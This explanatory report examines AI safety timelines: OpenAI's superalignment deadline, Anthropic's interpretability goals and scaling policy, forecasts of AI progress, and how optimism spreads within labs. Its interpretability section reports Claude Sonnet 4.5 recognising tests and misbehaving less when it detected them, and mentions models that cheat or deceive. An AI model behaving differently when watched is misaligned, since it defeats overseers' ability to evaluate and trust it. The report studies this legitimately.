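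Sutskever and Leike presented the goal as motivation and, to some extent, as a forecast. They called it incredibly ambitious and wrote that success was not guaranteed, but said they were optimistic that a focused effort could solve the problem. They did not give a probability of success.

The team did produce research, including an experiment published in December 2023 on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model and, with the best method, came close to the level of GPT-3.5. The team also helped launch a $10 million grant program. The deadline may have sped up this work by attracting staff and money, but nobody can observe what the same people would have done without it.

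Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the matter told *Fortune* that the team never received the promised 20%.

The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI has not technically missed the date, but the team responsible for meeting it lasted about ten months. The plan failed at a part that had looked easier than the research. It needed its leaders to stay, the computers to arrive and management to keep supporting the work when it competed with products. People who take an inside view of a research problem easily overlook such steps. Someone taking the outside view would have asked how often companies keep funding a long-term team for four years.

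OpenAI's pledge of computing power was also smaller than it may have sounded, because it covered 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023 and nothing it acquired later. If the company's total grew tenfold, the pledge would come to 2% of the new total.

OpenAI did not publicly tie any model release to the four-year goal, which limited the damage from abandoning it. The researchers who had planned their experiments around the promised computers relied on the goal most. Outsiders may also have worried less about superintelligence because a leading lab had a team working on the problem and a target date.

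### Reading models' minds by 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In the same essay, he also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for models. This is similar enough to what he described for 2027 that the earlier date looks more like a way to urge people on than his best guess. He wanted people to hurry because he thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before anyone could interpret them well.

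Amodei had some reason for hope. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, in one medium-sized model. In an exercise, one group of researchers hid a flaw in a model and several other groups found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be about 3% or less.

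Google DeepMind's interpretability team was less hopeful by the end of 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from that December, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that they were disappointed with progress toward fully reverse-engineering models and had turned to problems on which they could already test their methods. They described the more ambitious work as one bet among several, and did not say that it was useless or should stop.

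Their account of their own work shows how a team can stay hopeful while learning little. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into concepts. They measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the original activity, and the accuracy improved. But nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful, and the team felt it had learned little in the first six months.

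The researchers learned more once they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted, for example, that detectors built from these concepts would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler tools usually worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to find. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) told an audience, "It's really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research." A team in this position can meet every milestone and still have no evidence that the project will succeed.

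Partial understanding has still been useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehavior fell to 0% because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers found the pattern of internal activity that went with being tested and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. They got the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, while far from fully understanding how the model worked.

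Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now gave more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He described tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, some of which Anthropic uses for monitoring, but said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

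That makes the 2027 goal look hard to reach, but the change of direction does not mean Anthropic has given it up. The goal was to detect most problems, which may not require a complete account of the model. Working directly on detection may get the team there sooner. The team also has more reason to hurry, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what the models write.

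The goal probably sped up some work. Amodei announced it along with more investment in the field, and by October 2026 all of Anthropic's recent system cards (the reports it publishes about its models) included interpretability findings. But models that cheat or deceive would have created demand for interpretability tools anyway, and Lindsey gives that demand as a reason for his team's new priorities.

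Amodei's plans depended on interpretability being ready in time. He expected it to become a key part of testing the most capable models before release. He also argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of that time to get interpretability ready.

Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 safety roadmap that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished before the model's release. It also allowed some internal use of a new model before the alignment audit was complete. A company in that position can delay the model or proceed with less evidence than it had planned.

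### The case that the field became too gloomy

Pessimism can also rest on thin evidence. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on a promising approach because it misread a few early examples. Researchers had found neurons, the small computing units inside a network, that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If so, researchers could not read the neurons directly and first had to untangle the concepts with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

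Cammarata had helped establish that view. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread the concept of a car across several dog neurons, and it became a standard example of superposition. He now thinks they misinterpreted it, and writes that it was the only such circuit he ever saw. He retrained the old image model with modern improvements to its design, at the same size and on the same data. He could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained model's last layer, where researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the original.

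His figures for language models are more tentative. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he treats each direction, or pole, separately. In early checks of one model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related ones. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and whether one includes weak activity.

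Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on a different model. They switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activity in the parts of the model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

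These results came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number that had to stay on grew about twentyfold. A large model may therefore take more work to interpret, despite the smaller share. Goodfire's answer is to have AI agents do most of that work.

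To catch deception, a safety team also needs to know what a model is trying to do, and accurate descriptions of most of its neurons might not reveal a plan that involves thousands of them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret, though some of it probably does. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial reason to be hopeful.

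Even so, the argument matters when deciding how much to invest. If Cammarata is right, researchers lost years because they believed, partly because of one misread circuit, that the direct approach could not work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of DeepMind's new approach, raises a related worry that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simple alternatives on a task, the surviving methods will not necessarily produce understanding. Short tests protect a team from fooling itself, but they can also end a long project before it has had time to produce results.

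### What Anthropic hoped its policy would do

When Anthropic replaced much of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it published an unusual comparison of its hopes for the policy with the results. The policy, introduced in September 2023, was a set of if-then promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to put stricter protections in place. If it could not do so in time, it would pause.

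Anthropic intended the policy partly to force its staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching models, and this worked fairly well. To comply, they built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. The company activated the stricter set of protections in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost.

Anthropic also hoped that other companies would follow, and many did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and GovAI, a research organization, counts 11 other companies with such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish similar frameworks. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because governments were also pushing for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

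The policy also rested on forecasts, which did worse. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but when its models came close to some thresholds, the company could not be sure whether they had passed them. The models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

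The unclear thresholds also undermined Anthropic's plan to use each crossing as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could protect the model anyway, and did, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same. Anthropic had also hoped that by the time models were very dangerous, people would clearly see the danger and governments would help with protections that no company could provide alone, such as defenses against the most capable state hackers. By February 2026, Anthropic wrote, the political mood had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little support at the federal level.

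The hopes that came true were mostly about things Anthropic could do itself or other companies could copy easily. Those that failed required better science or cooperation that involved sacrifices. As in the deception example, several steps all had to succeed. The strictest promises could work only if the tests gave clear results, others accepted the evidence, and governments then acted. Anthropic had left the later safety levels largely undefined because it expected to know more by the time it needed them.

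Outsiders treated Anthropic's promise to pause as a reason to trust the company. But GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that a footnote had always allowed Anthropic to relax its standards in some circumstances if competitors did not match them. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause.

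Anthropic dropped the promise and replaced parts of the old policy with recommendations for the whole industry and a public roadmap of its own goals. It kept the protections it already had. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit that a commitment is unrealistic than to leave it in the policy when the company would not follow it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still count the change as a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning that the risks were serious. They also worry that companies that modeled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks in return.

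## How well AI developers judge the speed of AI progress

Whether a safety method is ready in time depends partly on how fast the models improve. People in AI have misjudged both that speed and the speed of their own work, sometimes guessing too high and sometimes too low. In early 2025, a group of programmers thought AI tools were saving them time when the tools were slowing them down. Forecasters repeatedly gave low odds to test results that models soon achieved. The evidence includes a randomized trial with working programmers, several sets of scored forecasts and an outside assessment of one frontier lab. It bears more directly on AI labs than studies of students or inventors do.

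### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for.

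| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

Some of the machine learning experts worked at frontier labs. The study had only 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would contradict every forecast in the table.

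The programmers had recorded their own working times throughout, but still believed at the end that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. They were free to ignore the AI tools when they expected no benefit. If they had judged the tools correctly and cared only about speed, being allowed to use them could hardly have slowed them down.

The measured slowdown is now out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. They also worked on large, mature projects that they already knew well, and Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other work or later models. Programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is more likely to have lasted, because better tools don't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without those tools.

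### Why the next trial was harder to interpret

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial had 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new programmers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

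METR nevertheless thinks AI probably did speed these programmers up, and by more than it measured, because the trial missed cases where AI would have helped most. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

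The time saving measured in a trial can depend heavily on which tasks programmers leave out. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on them. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI roughly halves the total time for all ten tasks, from 38 hours to about 19. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

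METR points out that only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. But a few missing tasks can account for most of the benefit, as in the example. The 4% was probably too low, but someone who had learned from the original trial to distrust enthusiastic programmers might have read it as proof that these programmers were still fooling themselves.

### What technical workers report

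Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI, but they rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, which were wrong in the original trial. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

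Gains in speed and gains in value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may do little for the project, and the researcher would not have built it without AI.

METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. People in its 2025 trial overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. In the survey, seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it contacted by email replied, and those with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. METR still considers the typical answers plausible.

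METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR suggests that this knowledge either made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect for optimism and become too skeptical. METR leans slightly toward the first explanation.

### Forecasts that progress outran

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt held a contest to predict AI models' scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters greatly underestimated progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, in which AI experts did even worse. In mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, experts in another survey predicted that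 it would be years before AI could write a high school history essay.

The most detailed comparison comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the relevant subjects and others superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the participants assigned to results AI later achieved.

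| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One outcome that forecasters had given a 2.3% chance could be bad luck, but these forecasters were surprised four times, always in the same direction. The four results count for less than four separate tests because they all depend on general progress in language models. The experts did better than the superforecasters here, unlike in Steinhardt's contest, so neither group has been reliably more accurate.

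The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Their low forecasts for AI therefore don't seem to come from general pessimism about technology.

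Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most with a few years' experience in AI, took a survey about what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
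| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were nearly right about research problems and mathematics, and too optimistic about software repairs. Their largest errors were about revenue and abilities that could do harm. They underestimated progress in hacking and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had not expected models to give much useful help to people without expert training, and some of the labs' strictest safeguards are meant to address the danger of such help.

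The FrontierMath forecast did not cover Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The rapid rise doesn't by itself show that a forecast failed, but a safety team that treated the 5% as a lasting limit on what models could do would have been badly wrong within 14 months.

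### How fast Anthropic was moving

A lab's leaders know about models that outsiders have never seen, so they should be better able to judge how fast AI is progressing. METR had a rare chance to check their judgment between August and October 2026, when its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

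Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

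In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rivals move faster. The benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended research may be slower.

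In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with METR's figure of about two and points out that an experiment someone sets up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

The two figures could both be roughly right, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. If the total doubles to four while computing power still adds one, algorithms have to add three, so algorithmic progress must have tripled. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers'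 labor and computers for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses,

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the rate with the same computers requires nine times as much labor. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement further, and Cotra settles on a very uncertain estimate of about ten.

That is close to 12, but only weak confirmation. Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate that progress has doubled, and other reasonable assumptions could easily have given a result of four. METR treats the Slack polls as very loose evidence. The comparison does show that a large gap between how fast people feel they work and how fast their company advances doesn't prove that they are deluded, because the two measure different things. The 2025 trial compared two measures of the same thing, so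 the gap it found did show that people had misjudged their speed.

### An estimate just below the threshold

Under Anthropic's policy, demanding precautions depend on whether the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, so whether it estimates 1.9 or 2.1 times that rate can determine if they apply. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It added that it was less confident about this than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

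According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version, which METR read, was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two."

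If the true figure followed a bell curve centered on 1.97, with an invented standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that it was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was more likely too high would lower that chance somewhat. "Not yet" may have been the best single answer, but readers who saw only that answer could not have known that the odds were nearly even.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

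METR (2026) had found a similar weakness in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, where Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR said that the survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also said that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR accepted the report's conclusion, but only because later evidence from other sources supported it.

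Two reports are too few to establish a habit, and Anthropic has not been complacent in public. In June 2026 it warned that AI was already speeding up AI development and argued for keeping the option to slow down or pause, according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders expected even less acceleration than the company did. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's earlier trial may have made people slower to believe reports of acceleration, though nobody has tested this.

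### Low expectations and lost time

Someone who expects slow progress may sound pessimistic about AI and still be complacent about its risks. Many of the forecasters in the 2025 survey expected fast progress and worried about the risks. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their high expectations of capability were mostly accurate for 2025, and when they misjudged dangerous abilities, they underestimated them.

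Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away at the old pace, and a safeguard against it takes one year to build. A lab that expects the old pace might start building in month 18 and plan to finish in month 30, with six months to spare. If the pace has doubled, the capability arrives in month 18, just as the work begins. The lab must then hold the model back for a year or use it without the safeguard. A lab that wrongly expects the doubled pace would start at once and finish in month 12, two years before it needs the safeguard.

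Expecting AI capabilities too early usually does a lab less harm than expecting them too late, but it can still cause problems. The lab may build a safeguard that does not suit the models that eventually arrive, and repeated false alarms make people harder to persuade later. Leaders who expect fast progress may also rush if they conclude that a rival will soon have the technology anyway.

Overestimating how much AI helps today can also delay work. If a safety team expects AI tools to shorten a 40-week project by 24%, it will allow about 30 weeks. If the tools instead slow the team as much as METR measured in early 2025, the project will take nearly 48. Today's tools are much better, but the team could still overestimate its own speedup, and the next model could arrive sooner than it expects. The project would then take longer than planned, and the team would have less time to finish it.

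A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is also little help in judging how dangerous those capabilities will be. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on questions settled by 2025 had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk.

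## How optimists come to lead, and how their beliefs spread through a lab

Optimists can end up running risky projects even if the field as a whole judges the risks correctly. The people who think a project is safest are the most likely to start it, and colleagues tend to give status to people who sound confident. A hopeful belief can then spread through a group, partly because the truth is more painful to admit when everyone else is ignoring it. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and short experiments. The simplest version of this account doesn't fit the heads of the largest labs, several of whom warn that their own technology could cause a catastrophe.

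### Why the most hopeful judge goes first

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any single member can start a project that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate the project's value, and the estimates contain errors. A harmful project will go ahead as soon as one member overestimates it enough. The chance of this is

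P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where V is the project's true value, N is the number of members who could start it, and F(x) is the probability that a member's error is below x.

Suppose the true value is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A member goes ahead only if their error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five members, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. The right-hand column of the table adds a shared bias that makes every member's estimate 0.5 too high on average.

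| Members who could start the project | Chance it goes ahead, no bias | Chance it goes ahead, shared optimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |

In the left-hand figures, the members' estimates are right on average, but those who go ahead with this project have overestimated its value by an average of about 1.5. This result doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or having an optimistic personality. An outsider who studied only those who went ahead would conclude that the field was full of optimists, just as they would if they studied the founders who start companies only when their rough estimates happen to be high.

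The projects that go ahead because of the curse are mostly mildly harmful ones, on which sensible people might disagree. If a project's true value were −2, at least one of five members would go ahead only 11% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how much more cautious each member should be. If the values of possible projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, members of a group of two should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and members of a group of four only on an estimate above 1. With four members, the stricter rule cuts the chance that the project worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to about 9%, but it also cuts the chance that a good project worth 0.5 goes ahead from 99% to 77%.

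*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, objects that people already face strong pressure to conform and that a rule of deference would add to it. The essay quotes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that mavericks have often defied their contemporaries to start what people now recognize as important progress. This is a good argument against deferring to others in general, but it is weaker when an action is hard to reverse and most of the harm would fall on people who had no say. One reader suggested that people should think independently but act together, which would keep the benefit of dissent without letting the most hopeful person decide for everyone.

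The calculation also assumes that the members' errors are independent, but AI labs draw on the same research and hire one another's staff. If five labs all made exactly the same error, the harmful project would go ahead only 16% of the time, as with a single lab, but in those cases no lab would see the problem.

### The boldest developer

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies similar reasoning to frontier AI. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth. Similarly, Trout argues, the company most willing to build powerful AI agents quickly is probably the one that most underestimates their dangers. Companies soon learn from accidents that happen often, but one that underestimates a rare catastrophe may see nothing go wrong for years. Trout concludes that frontier labs should have to buy insurance. Trout works for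 a company that insures AI systems, though that company did not fund the research.

Trout's inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because labs also differ in money, chips and talent. Suppose optimism and speed both follow bell curves across five labs. If speed depended on optimism alone, the fastest lab would on average be 1.2 standard deviations more optimistic than a typical one. If optimism explained only half the variation in speed, it would be 0.8 standard deviations more optimistic. The fastest lab might also have estimated the risk correctly and accepted it because it expects larger benefits or outsiders would bear most of the harm.

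Selection for optimists can continue after a lab opens, as worried employees leave. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives" (Umoh, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, 2026). *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists others who left labs over such concerns, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

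Departures can make a lab more optimistic without changing anyone's mind. If five members of a ten-person team put the risk of a catastrophe at 2%, three at 10% and two at 50%, the team's average estimate is 14%. The average falls to 5% if the two most worried members resign. Worried people also join labs to work on safety, and nobody has published a count that shows which effect is larger.

### Confidence and status

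People often can't observe a coworker's ability, so they use confidence as a sign of it. In experiments published in 2012, Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that people who overrated themselves gained status in their groups because others thought they were competent. The overconfident people spoke first, dominated the conversation and showed little deference.

Early experiments gave mixed results on whether overconfident people lose status once their actual performance is known. Eyewitnesses who had been confident and wrong lost credibility, and so did job applicants who had exaggerated an important skill. But in three studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, overconfident people kept their status even after others saw how they had performed.

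Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, attribute the disagreement to how people expressed their confidence. Participants compared two possible collaborators or advisers, one confident and one cautious. Some of the confident people stated their confidence, while others showed it only through their manner, such as posture and tone of voice. At first, participants preferred the confident person in both cases. After learning how both people had performed, they rated the overconfident person below the cautious one if the confidence had been stated, but still above if it had been shown only through manner.

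Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. If someone claims to be 95% sure, others can later point out that the claim was wrong, but a loud voice doesn't correspond to any particular percentage. In one experiment, the researchers clearly tied a person's confident manner to a checkable claim, and the manner stopped protecting the person's reputation.

If lab staff react in the same way, a researcher who writes that a safety method has a 90% chance of working by June can lose credibility if it doesn't, while a colleague who dismisses every doubt in a firm voice risks less. Ambitious people would then have a reason to avoid giving numbers, and a lab that wanted to promote good forecasters would have to ask everyone for numerical forecasts. Even that would help little with rare disasters, since the event that would expose the error may never happen.

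Participants in the experiments made brief judgments, often of people they had never met. Colleagues who have worked together for years know more about one another's records. The large meta-analysis of self-enhancement by Dufner and colleagues found that people who overrated themselves made their best impression on strangers.

### Confidence spreads between colleagues

Confident people may also make those around them more confident. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2020) report six studies of overplacement, the mistaken belief that one is better than others. People randomly assigned to work in pairs developed levels of overplacement similar to their partners'. In a more controlled experiment, people who observed an overconfident peer overrated their own standing more.

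The effect lasted for days and carried over to other kinds of task. It also spread indirectly, so that one person's overconfidence reached someone who had never met them. Participants did not report noticing any influence. The opposite result would have been plausible, because people often become more submissive with a dominant partner.

In studies by Cheng and colleagues, people picked up overconfidence only from members of their own group. In a lab, that would mean employees pick it up from their colleagues but not from equally confident people at a rival company. The researchers think this process could help explain why some organizations become far more overconfident than others, and they give the energy company Enron as an example. But their participants were ranking their own performance on tasks. An employee's belief that her lab is the most responsible is a different kind of judgment,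 and it may spread in other ways, such as through the hiring of people who already hold it.

### When denial is contagious

People may also share a false belief because they dread the truth. In *Groupthink* (2013), Roland Bénabou extended his work with Tirole on self-confidence and willpower to organizations. In the model, members of a group all receive the same bad news about a shared project, and each can accept or deny it. Those who deny it feel better for a while because they don't expect a loss, but they make worse decisions.

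In a simplified version, a member denies the news if

s × L > m

where L is the loss she would expect if she accepted the news, s is how much the expectation hurts, and m is the cost of acting on a false belief. The loss depends partly on what her colleagues do, and this is how one person's denial affects another's.

Suppose s is 0.5, m is 15, and an employee learns that a safety method has failed. If her colleagues accept the news, the company will delay the release and she will lose a bonus worth 10. Expecting that loss causes her distress of only 5, which is less than m, so she accepts the news too. If her colleagues deny the news, the company will go ahead with the release, and she expects an accident that would do her harm equal to 60. Facing that prospect would cause her distress of 30, which is more than m, so she joins the denial. The same people with the same evidence could therefore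 end up either accepting the news or denying it.

Denial spreads from one member to the others only if it makes the bad outcome worse for them. If it makes the outcome better for them, denial limits itself. Suppose the employee works on a long-shot research project that turns out to be unlikely to succeed. If her colleagues give up, she loses 40, but if they carry on, they will build tools that she can use elsewhere, and she loses only 10. The harm to her from facing the truth would be 20 in the first case and 5 in the second, so her colleagues' optimism makes it easier for her to be realistic.

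If Bénabou is right, unrealistic optimism is most contagious where it does the most damage. When a team is stubbornly hopeful about a research idea, its colleagues may still judge the idea clearly, but denial about an unsafe release would spread. A lab's staff would also find it hard to escape their dread of a disaster by resigning. An employee who expects an ordinary company to fail can sell her shares and find another job, but one who thinks her company's AI could kill everyone is in as much danger after leaving as before.

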